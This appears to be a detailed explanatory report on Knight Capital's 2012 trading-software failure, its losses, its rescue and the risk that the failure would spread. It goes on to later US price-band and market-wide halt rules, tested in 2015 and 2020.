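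In 2012, Knight prepared for a new NYSE program meant to attract small investors' orders to the exchange. The SEC approved the program on 3 July, and it was due to start on 1 August. *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012) counted 35 changes to the NYSE's trading rules that year, three of them issued on the day of the failure in addition to the new program. Frequent changes give brokers more chances to make mistakes, and less than a month is a short time to finish and test new code. But the errors behind this failure were simple, and a second person checking the installation could have found the last one in minutes.

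Knight's programmers wrote new code for the NYSE program to replace Power Peg. They also reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order. A "yes" meant that the order was for the NYSE program on a server with the new code, but it started Power Peg on a server with the old code. Reusing the flag was therefore safe only if all eight servers had the new code.

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician failed to copy it to the eighth server. No one checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to do so.

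When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg. Suppose a customer had asked to buy 500 shares, and the router was sending child orders of 100. A working counter would have stopped the router after the fifth purchase. Without one, the router kept sending child orders. The customer was owed only 500 shares, so every later purchase belonged to Knight. Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders were complete, but that information did not reach the router.

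In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to some four million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That is nearly 19,000 trades per parent order and almost 1,500 trades a second, with an average of about 100 shares per trade. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 of the stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74.

### Five controls inside Knight

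Knight checked orders for errors in several systems, including the one customers used to submit them, but all those checks came before the router. They could not have caught this failure, because the 212 parent orders were genuine and the error arose when the router turned them into child orders.

Knight most obviously lacked a control that compared the orders entering the router with those leaving it. If a parent order is for 500 shares and the router has already bought 500, the next child order must be wrong. The SEC gave such a comparison as an example of what the rule called for. The delay would have been small, since Power Peg's own counter had once done much the same job, though a firm that competes on speed might be reluctant to add such a check.

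Knight's other controls failed for different reasons.

#### The warning e-mails

From about 8:01 a.m., as the router processed some customers' orders for pre-market trading, an internal system began e-mailing a group of Knight staff. The 97 e-mails it sent before the market opened at 9:30 mentioned the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled".

Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them as they came in. The wording may not have helped, because a message that an obsolete function is disabled sounds reassuring. No order should have been calling on Power Peg nine years after Knight had stopped using it, and a reader who understood that had almost an hour and a half to find the eighth server before the faulty orders began. After 9:30, the engineers could still have used the e-mails to work out which piece of code to look for, but nobody did.

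#### The price cap

Knight limited how far from the market price its orders could trade. A buy order could trade at most 9.5 percent above the best selling price on any exchange when the router received the parent order, and a sell order at most 9.5 percent below the best buying price at that time. If the best selling price was $20, a buy order could trade at up to $21.90.

The cap did not apply to orders that Knight received before the open and meant for the opening auction, which, according to the SEC, included the 212 parent orders. If it had applied, it would have done more to limit price moves than to limit Knight's loss, because the router could still have bought any number of shares at up to $21.90. The cap would have mattered mainly in the stocks that moved about 10 percent or more, and the faulty orders in the other stocks would have continued.

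#### The $2 million limit

The unwanted shares went into an internal account, the 33 Account, which held trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled customer order. Knight had limited the account's gross position, the combined value of shares owned and shares owed, to $2 million. On 1 August, the position grew to more than 3,000 times that limit.

Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, and at that rate the account would have passed its limit in less than one second. The orders came more slowly at first, but even at a hundredth of that rate, the account would have passed the limit in less than a minute and a half. The limit had no effect because it was only a number for people to keep in mind, and no program connected it to the router.

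An automatic stop at $2 million might have been impractical, since the account held several kinds of position and could have passed that level on an ordinary busy day. The market access rule required a limit on the whole firm, which could have been much higher. At its average pace, the router would have reached a hypothetical limit of $500 million in under three and a half minutes. An automatic block at that point would have left Knight with less than a tenth of the position it actually acquired.

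Knight knew how to build such a block. The SEC noted that one of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when their profits or losses passed a limit, but the firm had nothing similar for the router.

#### The monitoring screen

Knight monitored risk mainly through PMON, a screen that displayed positions after trades had taken place. It gave no automatic warnings and did not show limits, so staff had to remember that the 33 Account was supposed to stay below $2 million. When trading was heavy, PMON fell behind and its figures became inaccurate.

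Even so, the screen partly worked. Senior staff saw a large position building in the 33 Account at the open, but they could not quickly tell where it was coming from because the account collected leftover positions from several sources.

#### The missing plan

Knight had no written procedure for a serious technical failure, and its engineers had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. By contrast, *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No 'Off' Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012) reports that Howard Tai, an analyst who had worked at several high-speed trading firms, said all of them had an automatic kill switch. In the same article, David Lauer, a former trader at another high-speed firm, said that even a minute or two of bad orders would have surprised him.

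### The repair that spread the fault

Knight had no plan for disconnecting, so it relied on its engineers to find and fix the problem while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it.

This guess was understandable, because the new code was the obvious change that morning and going back to the previous version is a common response when new software seems to misbehave. But the previous version contained Power Peg, and orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes". That flag now started the broken function on each of the seven servers.

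If flagged orders were spread evenly over the eight servers, one in eight went wrong before the engineers removed the new code from the other seven, and all of them went wrong afterwards. The effect on the total number of trades is harder to judge, because each parent order that had already reached Power Peg kept producing child orders, so the eighth server alone could have done a great deal of damage. The SEC says the 212 parent orders arrived before the open, but it also finds that new incoming orders set off Power Peg on the seven servers after the code was removed. Perhaps Knight received some of the orders before 9:30 and the router processed them later, or perhaps only most of the 212 arrived before the open.

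Trading volume gives a rough idea of how the failure grew. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues compared trading in all NYSE stocks that morning with the average of the previous seven days. Trading was 12 percent above average in the first minute, 116 percent above it in the third, and about six times the average at 9:58. This growth is consistent with a fault that spread from one server to eight, but it doesn't prove that the spread caused it. The SEC didn't say when the removal happened, and trading usually slows after the open, so even a steady stream of extra orders would grow relative to normal volume.

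### What ended the orders

People ended them, and no automatic control is known to have played a part.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:01 | First "Power Peg disabled" e-mail |
| 9:30 | Market opens and the faulty orders begin |
| about 9:35 | NYSE officials telephone Knight |
| 9:45 | Single-stock pauses come into force for the day |
| 9:58 | NYSE volume peaks at about six times its recent average |
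| about 10:15 | Volume is close to normal and Knight's 45 minutes are over |

It is less certain who cut the connection. The SEC wrote that Knight stopped sending the orders, but did not describe how. A Wall Street Journal report, quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), cited unnamed sources who said that NYSE officials called Knight at about 9:35 to ask about strange price moves in dozens of stocks, and had to call several times before they decided to shut the firm off. The NYSE's chief executive, Duncan Niederauer, confirmed that the exchange had contacted Knight within minutes of the open, but did not say in that account that it had disconnected the firm.

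Both versions could be true. The NYSE could refuse Knight's orders on its own market, but the router was built to send orders to many venues, so someone at Knight probably had to stop it as well. Volume fell sharply after 9:58 but took about 17 more minutes to return to near normal, which suggests that the orders ended in stages, perhaps as the NYSE cut its connection or as Knight's engineers shut down one server after another.

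The delay came mainly because Knight looked for the cause before stopping the orders. Within about five minutes, the NYSE's call had given Knight's managers a reason to act, and their own screen had already shown them a position they could not explain. According to the Journal's sources, traders and supervisors then had trouble locating the problem in Knight's systems. Two people briefed on the matter told Bloomberg News that staff looked through eight sets of software before they understood what had happened. The mixed contents of the 33 Account made the search harder, and removing the new code took time and made the problem worse.

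Disconnecting the router would have left customers' orders unfilled on the first morning of a program that Knight had prepared for, and a manager who disconnected it over a false alarm would have had to explain the decision. But each further minute of searching added, on average, almost $150 million to Knight's unwanted positions. If someone had disconnected the router at 9:35, Knight would have held about $740 million of them at that average rate, and probably less, because the orders were still building up. The engineers could then have looked for the fault with the router off.

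### Why Knight's capital was not a brake

Knight had no program that compared orders across the whole firm with its capital, so that capital could only absorb losses after they occurred, not stop orders from reaching an exchange. Knight had set position limits for some trading groups, but these counted only shares already traded, not orders still waiting to trade. A group could therefore be within its limit and still have enough outstanding orders to take it far over.

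The market access rule was supposed to link a firm's capital to its order entry. With a firm-wide limit in place there, Knight's capital would have determined how much the router could buy and sell before it stopped. Without one, the router sent orders regardless of how much capital Knight had, and nothing checked whether Knight could afford the resulting trades. The losses forced it to seek a rescue within days. Another 45 minutes at the same average pace would have doubled its unwanted positions to more than $13 billion.

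## August 2012: who bore Knight's loss and how close it came to spreading

Knight's faulty orders had stopped by about 10:15 a.m. on Wednesday 1 August. Share trades at the time settled after three business days, so on Monday 6 August Knight would have to pay for about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought by mistake and deliver about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It could avoid this only if the exchanges cancelled the trades or someone else took over the positions.

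### Six securities out of 148

The NYSE found irregular trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares* (2012). It cancelled trades at prices at least 30 percent above or below the stock's opening price. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange* lists the cutoff for each security, and CNBC's *NYSE to Cancel Trades in 6 Stocks Affected by Glitch* names five of the six companies. The last column below gives the opening price calculated from each cutoff.

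| Security | Trades cancelled | Implied opening price |
|---|---|---|
| Wizzard Software | at or above $4.68 | $3.60 |
| China Cord Blood | at or above $3.22 | $2.48 |
| American Reprographics | at or above $5.71 | $4.39 |
| Quicksilver | at or above $5.91 | $4.55 |
| E-House | at or below $3.30 | $4.71 |
| UTG RT (apparently a right to buy fund shares) | at or below $0.0497 | $0.07 |

Wizzard rose above $14 that morning. Anyone who bought it at $14, including Knight, had the trade canceled and got the money back, but a purchase at $4.60 stood even though that was 28 percent above the opening price. All six securities with canceled trades opened below $5, while Knight's positions averaged about $17 for each share the router traded. The cancellations therefore probably removed only a small part of Knight's loss.

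Knight's trades also left some outsiders worse off. The SEC found in its settlement order, *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), that in 75 stocks Knight's trading made up more than 20 percent of volume and contributed to price moves of over 5 percent. Investors who were buying the same stocks as Knight paid too much, while those selling to it did well. These trades stood unless the price was off by at least 30 percent.

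### Why the other trades stood

Knight wanted many more of its trades cancelled, but the SEC held to the rules it had approved after the Flash Crash, according to a Wall Street Journal article discussed in Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial* (2012). Those rules left officials little discretion. In May 2010 officials had chosen the 60 percent threshold after the event, but the new rules set it in advance at 30 percent for any event involving 20 or more securities. Under the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010), exchanges could also no longer cite "extraordinary market conditions" to cancel trades at prices nearer the market, and they could make an exception for a computer malfunction only if the fault was in their own systems, not in a broker's router.

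The thresholds for cancelling trades gave Knight less relief because its error affected so many stocks. If the router had malfunctioned in a single $60 stock, the exchanges could have cancelled trades at least 3 percent away from the reference price. For an error in ten stocks, the threshold would usually have been 10 percent. A high threshold makes sense in a general crash, when many prices may be moving for a good reason, but the rule did not distinguish between a crash and one firm's mistake. Even a 10 percent threshold would have left Knight with a large loss, because it lost on average less than 7 percent of the value of its positions.

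About ten years before its 2012 loss, Knight sold a million of its own shares by mistake. Officials voided the trades and Knight suffered almost no consequences, according to a Bloomberg report quoted on the blog It's a Weird Weird Weird World (2012). SEC chairman Schapiro defended the stricter approach in autumn 2012. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* quotes her as seeing no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's technology mistakes. She wanted firms to understand that misusing technology could threaten their survival.

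There is also a reasonable argument for voiding all the trades. Doing so would have taken roughly $440 million of gains from the firms that had traded with Knight. If 200 firms had shared that equally, each would have lost $2.2 million, which few trading firms would have struggled to pay. Leaving the trades in place put the whole loss on Knight and nearly destroyed it.

But many of those firms had probably made offsetting trades within seconds, and cancelling only their trades with Knight would have left them holding positions they did not want. Knight had raised this danger with the SEC in 2010. Cancelling four million trades would have spread Knight's unwanted positions among its trading partners. Schapiro made a related point in the week of the error, crediting clear cancellation rules with giving the market certainty, in a statement quoted in CMS's *SEC* (2012).

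Not every market made firms bear the losses from their own trading mistakes. In August 2013, a faulty upgrade at Goldman Sachs sent out many mispriced options orders. Two options exchanges owned by the NYSE's parent company cancelled about 80 percent of the erroneous contracts traded there, according to Better Markets' *Goldman losses from options glitch in tens of millions* (2013).

### Selling $6.65 billion of shares in one evening

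Knight did not want to sell its positions on the open market. According to CNBC's sources, quoted in The Markets Are Open's *All Eyes on Knight Capital Group Inc* (2012), its executives waited until trading closed at 4:00 p.m. and then looked for a single buyer. Goldman Sachs took all the positions in one block that evening. The next morning Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that it had traded out of the entire position at a pre-tax loss of about $440 million.

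Selling the shares gradually would have been dangerous because the router's buying had pushed up many of the prices. Knight's selling would have pushed them back down, and its buying would have raised the prices of the stocks it had to buy back. Other traders would soon have noticed and traded ahead of Knight.

A block sale was possible partly because the two sides of the position nearly offset each other. Knight owned $350 million more in shares than it owed, so if every stock had fallen 5 percent, the holder would have lost only about $17.5 million. The greater risk was that the stocks Knight owned would fall while those it owed rose. If each side had moved 5 percent in those directions, the holder would have lost $332.5 million.

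CNBC reported that Goldman charged Knight $440 million, but only part of this was a fee or discount if the positions were already showing a loss at the closing prices. If they were down $200 million by 4:00 p.m., for example, Goldman's discount would have been $240 million, or 3.6 percent of the combined value of the long and short positions. The discount was at most the full $440 million, or 6.6 percent of that value, unless the positions were in profit at the close, which is unlikely.

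The sale was probably the most important step in containing the damage, after stopping the router. It fixed the size of the loss and moved the remaining price risk to a much larger firm. It also gave Knight a source for the shares it had to deliver. Knight had sold them without first arranging to borrow them, which broke the SEC's short-selling rules. Without a quick way to obtain them, it would have failed to deliver to many of its buyers.

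The estimate of the loss later rose. Financial Planning put it at $457.6 million, and Knight Capital Group (2012) reported $461.1 million in its third-quarter results in October. That total included related costs after 1 August, so the increase does not necessarily mean that Goldman paid less than Knight had first thought.

A press report, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012), put Knight's loss for the quarter much higher, at $764.3 million, and attributed it to the failure. Nearly half of that was an accounting entry of $373.4 million, which reflected how cheaply Knight had sold new shares to its rescuers. This entry measures a transfer from the old shareholders to the new ones, not a loss on the trades of 1 August.

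### The loss against Knight's capital

Equity is what a company's owners would have left if the company sold all its assets at their stated values and paid its debts. A trading loss reduces equity first, so lenders and trading partners lose nothing until the equity is gone. Knight's equity absorbed the loss in this way but did not limit it, because it was not linked to the router.

The first two columns of figures below compare the final loss with several amounts in Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-Q* (2012), its report for the quarter to 30 June. The last two give estimates of how many minutes of faulty trading would have lost each amount.

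| Measure at 30 June 2012 | Amount | Loss of $461.1 million as a share | Minutes if the loss grew steadily | Minutes if the loss accelerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | $1,497.0 million | 31% | 146 | 81 |
| Equity without goodwill and other intangible assets | $1,064.0 million | 43% | 104 | 68 |
| Cash and equivalents | $364.8 million | 126% | 36 | 40 |
| Liquidity pool held for emergencies | $293.6 million | 157% | 29 | 36 |
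| Net capital of the two main US brokers | $291.8 million | 158% | 28 | 36 |

The steady estimate assumes that each of the 45 minutes added the same amount, about $10.2 million, to the eventual loss. On that basis, the fault could have run for another 101 minutes before it wiped out Knight's equity. But that equity included goodwill and other intangible assets, such as customer relationships, which are hard to sell in a crisis and which Knight wrote down by $143 million that autumn. Without these assets, Knight's equity would have lasted another 59 minutes.

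The accelerating estimate is probably more realistic. A router that buys twice as many shares is likely to push their prices further from normal, and the buyer of a larger block will want a larger discount. If the loss per share grows in proportion to the size of the position, doubling the position quadruples the total loss. Then

loss after t minutes = $461.1 million × (t ÷ 45)²

By this formula, the loss would have reached Knight's equity without intangibles after 68 minutes and its full equity after 81, which is 23 to 36 minutes longer than the fault ran. Both estimates assume that the position grew at an even pace, that somebody would still have bought the position that evening, and that tax relief came too late to help. Trading was slower at first, so the remaining time may have been shorter.

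The lower rows show that Knight was in trouble well before its equity ran out. The law requires a broker to hold a minimum amount of net capital, which is the liquid funds it has above its debts. Knight's two main US brokers, which merged at the end of June, held more than 13 times the combined minimum of $21.7 million, but the loss was about 21 times that minimum. Rules that set the minimum by the ordinary size of a broker's business offered little protection against an error of this kind.

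Knight maintained that its brokers had met their net capital requirements "at all times", but the SEC later listed "significant net capital problems" among the consequences of the error. Knight's claim is hard to accept for the morning of 1 August. When a broker calculates net capital, it deducts a safety margin from the value of its shares. If the deduction was 15 percent, a common figure for listed shares, it came to $525 million on the unwanted purchases alone, far more than the $291.8 million of net capital the brokers had in June. The claim is easier to believe for the end of the day, after the sale to Goldman. But the trading loss still exceeded the brokers' June net capital by about $150 million, so they must have received money from the parent company or had more capital than in June.

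### Five days from error to rescue

Knight still had about two-thirds of its equity after the loss, yet it acknowledged in its filing that there had been substantial doubt about whether it could stay in business. Its problem was short-term funding. The company had $9.2 billion of assets, but it had pledged many of them to lenders or needed up to five business days to sell them. Some of its credit lines let the lender refuse new loans and demand immediate repayment of existing ones.

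Knight regularly tested whether it could survive two weeks of severe stress, including an operational failure, and had passed the test throughout the second quarter. It considered the first one to three days the most critical. But in a single morning it lost $440 million, one and a half times its liquidity pool.

Shareholders reacted as if the company might fail. Knight's stock dropped 32 percent on Wednesday and another 63 percent on Thursday, to $2.58, as Popper reported in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012). Those falls imply a price of about $10.25 before the error. Knight had 97.8 million shares outstanding, so its market value fell by about $750 million in two days, far more than the $440 million trading loss.

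Knight spent the weekend looking for a buyer or investors. An outright sale would have allowed holders of $375 million of its convertible notes to demand repayment, according to InvestmentNews' *On the ropes, Knight Capital seeks buyers*. An analyst quoted there also saw a risk that Knight would breach the terms of its bank loans.

On Monday morning, Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that six firms had invested $400 million in the company. They were Blackstone, Getco, Stephens, Stifel, TD Ameritrade and Jefferies, the investment bank that had designed the deal. At least two had reasons of their own to keep Knight open. TD Ameritrade relied on it to carry out customers' trades, and Getco, a high-frequency trading firm, would merge with it a year later.

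The investors received preferred shares paying 2 percent a year, which they could convert into ordinary stock at $1.50 a share. Converting all of them would create 266.7 million new shares, or 73 percent of the enlarged company. Knight also agreed to add three directors to its board.

An issue of that size would normally have needed a shareholder vote. The NYSE let Knight skip it under an exception for companies whose survival is at risk, and also agreed to shorten the usual ten-day notice to shareholders. Knight Capital Group (2012) said in a separate notice that it had needed the money before the market opened on Monday, and that without the deal its daily funding might have stopped and its trading partners might have withdrawn their support. Knight had to show serious danger to qualify for the exception, so it had a motive to stress the risk, just as it had a motive to play it down on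 2 August. But Knight accepted such harsh terms, which suggests that the danger was real.

Knight's pre-rescue shareholders bore most of the loss. Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-Q Quarterly Report* (2013) lists 374.8 million ordinary shares by May 2013, so someone who had owned 1 percent of Knight before the rescue now owned about a quarter of 1 percent. Taxpayers indirectly bore part of the loss too. ABI's *Knight Says Company May Suffer More Losses from Trade Error* reports that Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, estimated the after-tax loss at $270 million, which implies about $170 million in lower tax bills. On 1 July 2013, Knight and Getco combined to form KCG Holdings.

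### Who would have paid next

If Knight had failed before the rescue, who lost money would have depended on the day, because the clearing house for shares did not guarantee trades immediately. Until a rule change described in the Federal Register in December 2016, its guarantee usually began at midnight on the day after the trade. For the trades of 1 August, that was midnight on Thursday.

Before then, the firms that had traded with Knight carried the risk. If Knight had defaulted, a firm that had sold it shares at $20 would still have had the shares, but they might have been worth only $18.50 by the time it found another buyer. A default would have affected these firms much like the mass cancellation that the SEC had refused, but without an official list of void trades. Goldman would have been one of them, because it was waiting for Knight to complete the block sale.

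After midnight on Thursday, the clearing house would have had to complete the trades. Knight cleared nearly all its US share trades itself, so no larger broker stood between it and the clearing house. The clearing house would first have used Knight's deposit, which it set to cover, with 99 percent confidence, the cost of selling a failed member's positions over three days. If that had not been enough, the clearing house and its other members would have borne the rest of the loss.

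Those deposits can also add to a weak firm's troubles. At a hypothetical rate of 5 percent, Knight's unwanted positions would have required a deposit of $332.5 million, more than its brokers' surplus of net capital in June. The clearing house also charged extra to members whose required deposit exceeded that surplus. Such demands protect the other members, but they come when a troubled member has the least money and can cause it to fail. Knight removed most of the reason for such a demand by selling to Goldman on the day of the error. If the block sale settled on the normal schedule, it largely cancelled out the original trades, and Knight owed mainly the difference. Knight reported that it remained in good standing with the clearing houses throughout.

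### How close the failure came to spreading

The broad market hardly reacted. At 12:45 p.m. on the day of the error, the Dow was up 0.25 percent, according to WGBH (2012). By then, Knight had told customers to send their orders for NYSE-listed stocks elsewhere, and they were able to.

If Knight had closed, other firms could have replaced its tenth of US share trading by increasing their own business by about 11 percent, a modest increase in a market where daily volume often varies by more than that. Christopher Nagy, a consultant who had worked at TD Ameritrade, told Popper that large retail brokers would probably find alternatives to Knight, but that smaller banks and brokers might have trouble doing so immediately. Some customers stayed away for a time. Gandel reported in *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (2012) that trading on Knight Match, a Knight system popular with high-frequency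 traders, fell in August.

Knight's closure would also have affected people with no connection to the faulty router. Two months earlier, Knight had bought a futures business, and it guaranteed the obligations of that business's customers to clearing houses and other brokers. It was a designated market maker on the NYSE. It had also issued reverse mortgages, which let older homeowners borrow against their houses, and had promised those borrowers up to about $300 million more. If Knight had failed, they would have had to wait for another firm to take over the loans. None of these businesses was large enough to endanger the financial system.

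Lenders could have spread the damage by selling the assets Knight had pledged to them, which included $1.37 billion of shares at the end of June. Selling those shares quickly would have lowered some prices, but the router had bought more than twice as much in 45 minutes without moving the main indexes much.

Knight's loss of capital nevertheless worried regulators more than the Flash Crash had, according to experts cited in the Journal article, because it threatened a central firm in the market. Andrew Ceresney, an enforcement director at the SEC, said in 2013 that Knight's violations had put "both the firm and the markets at risk". Although the main indexes barely moved in August 2012, a large broker began to lose funding, which is how contagion often starts. Prices had fallen much further in May 2010, but they recovered the same afternoon and every clearing member paid on time.

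The loss did not spread beyond Knight, and there is no sign that it caused another firm to fail, miss a payment or lose funding. Knight came very close to failure, perhaps within hours, but a wider crisis would have required several more things to go wrong. The most likely route would have been a longer malfunction combined with no buyer for the positions. On the estimate that assumes accelerating losses, 90 minutes of faulty trading would have cost Knight about $1.8 billion, more than all its equity. Its trading partners or the clearing house would then have had to cover the shortfall, roughly $350 million even if every other asset had kept its full value.

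The calm market also helped. Goldman could price a large block of shares that evening because most stocks were trading normally, and six investors could find $400 million over a weekend because they had no emergencies of their own. If Knight's router had failed on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when many firms had stopped trading to check their own data, Knight might have found no buyer, and any buyer would have demanded a much larger discount.

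## 2013 to 2026: limit up-limit down and later tests of trading halts

The limit up-limit down price bands began operating on 8 April 2013, almost three years after the Flash Crash and eight months after Knight's failure, so they contained neither. The exchanges had proposed them in April 2011 to replace the single-stock pauses, according to the Federal Register, and the SEC approved them two months before Knight's router failed. Applying the rule to the earlier events gives a rough idea of the harm it could have prevented, and later crises give some evidence of how well halts work.

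### How the price bands work

A single-stock pause began after the price had already moved too far. Limit up-limit down forbids the trades that would take it there. The full text of the rule, which the exchanges have amended many times, is in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). It works in four steps:

1. A central data processor calculates a reference price, which is the average price of the stock's trades over the previous five minutes. It publishes a new one only when the average has moved by at least 1 percent, and each one lasts at least 30 seconds.
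2. The processor sets a lower and an upper band at a fixed percentage from the reference price. No venue may trade the stock outside them.
3. If the lowest offer to sell on any exchange drops to the lower band, or the highest offer to buy rises to the upper one, the stock enters a limit state. It can still trade at the band. The limit state ends if, within 15 seconds, other traders fill all the orders waiting there or their owners cancel them.
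4. Otherwise the listing exchange pauses the stock for five minutes on every venue and then tries to reopen it with an auction. The other venues must wait for new bands.

The width of the bands depends on the type of stock and its closing price the day before.

| Previous closing price | S&P 500 and Russell 1000 companies, heavily traded funds | Other stocks and funds |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
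| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less |

The first reference price of the day is normally the listing exchange's opening price. From 3:35 p.m. the widths double for the first group and for any stock at $3 or less. They also doubled between 9:30 and 9:45 a.m. until February 2020, when the amendment approved in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) took effect. If a pause is still in effect in the last ten minutes of the trading day, the stock goes straight to its closing auction.

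Because the reference price is an average, sudden and steady moves have different effects. A share that falls by 2 percent a minute for five minutes ends about 5 percent below its five-minute average and reaches a 5 percent band. The same fall would have triggered the old 10 percent single-stock pause. A sudden drop reaches the band at 5 percent, half the size needed to trigger the old pause.

The LULD Plan Operating Committee, the exchanges' committee that runs the rule, counted 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses in 2025 (*Annual Report for 2025*, 2026). Only about one limit state in nine led to a pause. Many of the other prices might have turned within 15 seconds without the rule, so the low share doesn't show that the rule works. About 17 percent of the pauses came in the first 15 minutes of trading, which make up 4 percent of the day and include the time when Knight's router failed.

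### Accenture with a price band

Accenture traded at $41.01 at 2:40 p.m. on 6 May 2010 and at $38 at 2:46. If the price fell evenly between those times, its average over the five minutes to 2:46 was about $39.25. Accenture was not in the S&P 500, so the width of its limit up-limit down band would have depended on whether it was in the Russell 1000.

| Reference price | Lowest permitted price, 5% band | Lowest permitted price, 10% band |
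|---|---|---|
| $41.01 (price at 2:40) | $38.96 | $36.91 |
| $39.25 (estimated average at 2:46) | $37.29 | $35.33 |
| $38.00 (price at 2:46) | $36.10 | $34.20 |

The middle row is the best estimate. The bottom row covers the case in which most trades came late in the five minutes, which would have lowered the average. On any of these figures, nobody could have sold Accenture for a cent. The rule would also have helped the people who sold at about $30, whose trades the exchanges let stand.

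Accenture's best bid fell to about $30 between 2:46 and 2:47:47. If the price fell evenly over that time, it would have reached either band in the middle row within about 40 seconds. A pause would have begun by about 2:47 and lasted until about 2:52. The E-mini had regained most of its loss by 2:48:30, so Accenture would probably have reopened near its normal price.

The bands would have had less effect on the start of the crash. They don't cover futures, and although the E-mini fell 5.1 percent in five and a half minutes, it was less than 5 percent below its own recent average for most of that time. The bands would also have paused many securities at once, since one in seven traded at least 10 percent below its 2:40 price. Arbitrageurs could not then have sold the paused shares to offset the futures they were buying.

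### Knight's stocks with price bands

The SEC counted 75 stocks that moved more than 5 percent and 37 that moved more than 10 percent while Knight was trading them heavily. If all of these moves had been fast and every stock had had a 5 percent band, limit up-limit down might have paused 75 of the 154 stocks that Knight's router traded. The count of 37 is a better guide to how many would have paused, because a fast move of more than 10 percent would have breached either of the two main band widths.

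Even 37 may be too high, because the counts measure the size of each move but not its speed. A share that rises 12 percent evenly over 45 minutes is never as much as 1 percent above its five-minute average. Under the 2013 version of the rule, the bands were also twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of trading. But the counts leave out stocks that moved sharply while Knight's share of trading was smaller. A guess of 20 to 40 paused stocks seems reasonable, compared with the five or six that exchanges actually paused.

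The router would have kept trading the rest. A price band applies to one stock, regardless of who is trading or how much that firm has bought elsewhere. In most of the 154 stocks, Knight's orders were at ordinary prices, so venues would have had no reason under this rule to refuse them. If 37 stocks had each been paused for a total of ten minutes, the pauses would have covered 370 of the 6,930 stock-minutes, or about 5 percent. Assuming the router traded evenly, that would have cut Knight's $6.65 billion position by about $355 million. With 75 stocks, the reduction would have been about $720 million.

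The bands would have been more useful to other investors. Wizzard Software opened at about $3.60 and reached $14.76. With a 10 percent band, the price would have needed about 15 steps to climb that far, and the 14 pauses between them would have lasted at least 70 minutes in total. A reopening auction could have moved the price by more than 10 percent, since the bands do not apply to auctions. But in most cases the rule would have prevented the kind of Wizzard trade that the exchanges later cancelled.

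### August 2015: repeated pauses in funds

The first severe test came on Monday 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after falls in US and foreign markets. The SEC found that exchanges paused trading 1,278 times that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of those pauses, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each, while four-fifths of such products had none.

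Nearly half of the shares the funds owned did not start trading at the open on the New York Stock Exchange, so market makers had trouble valuing and hedging the funds, as in 2010. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also swung wildly even though all Nasdaq-listed shares had opened on time. SEC economists Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, traced the pauses to a surge in trading combined with a withdrawal of buy and sell orders. Funds that normally moved closely with the S&P 500 were more likely to pause. Sell orders with no minimum price added to the pressure, as they had in 2010, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*.

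The rule can turn one pause into several, because the reopening price becomes the new reference price. Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $50 a share, but so few buyers take part in the auction that the fund reopens at $40. With a 10 percent band, it cannot trade above $44. Buyers who know its real value push the price up to that limit, where the band delays further recovery and can set off another pause.

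SEC chair Mary Jo White said in a speech that some funds traded far below the value of their holdings that morning, according to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*. A price band makes a sudden fall from $57 to 15 cents, like that of Vanguard's fund in the Flash Crash, close to impossible. But it does not restore the arbitrage that keeps a fund's price close to the value of its holdings, and pausing trading in the fund or its holdings can interrupt that arbitrage further.

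### March 2020: four market-wide halts

The market-wide circuit breaker has also changed since 2010 and is now based on the S&P 500. A fall of 7 or 13 percent from the previous close stops all share and share-option trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens at 3:25 p.m. or later. A fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day. As the Covid-19 pandemic spread in March 2020, 7 percent falls halted trading four times in eight trading days. The times and prices below come from the exchanges' own review, *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

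| Date | Halt began | After trading resumed | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | Rose to 5.5% below the previous close, then fell | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | Rose somewhat, then fell | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | Reopened lower, recovered, then fell late in the day | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | Fell further, then rallied | 5.2% |

On three of the four days, the market closed below the level that had triggered the halt. A halt meant to stop panic can still succeed if prices then fall for good reasons and trading stays orderly. The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. Its main evidence was that second-to-second price swings died down quickly after trading resumed and did not build up again through the day. It also found that every S&P 500 stock had reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

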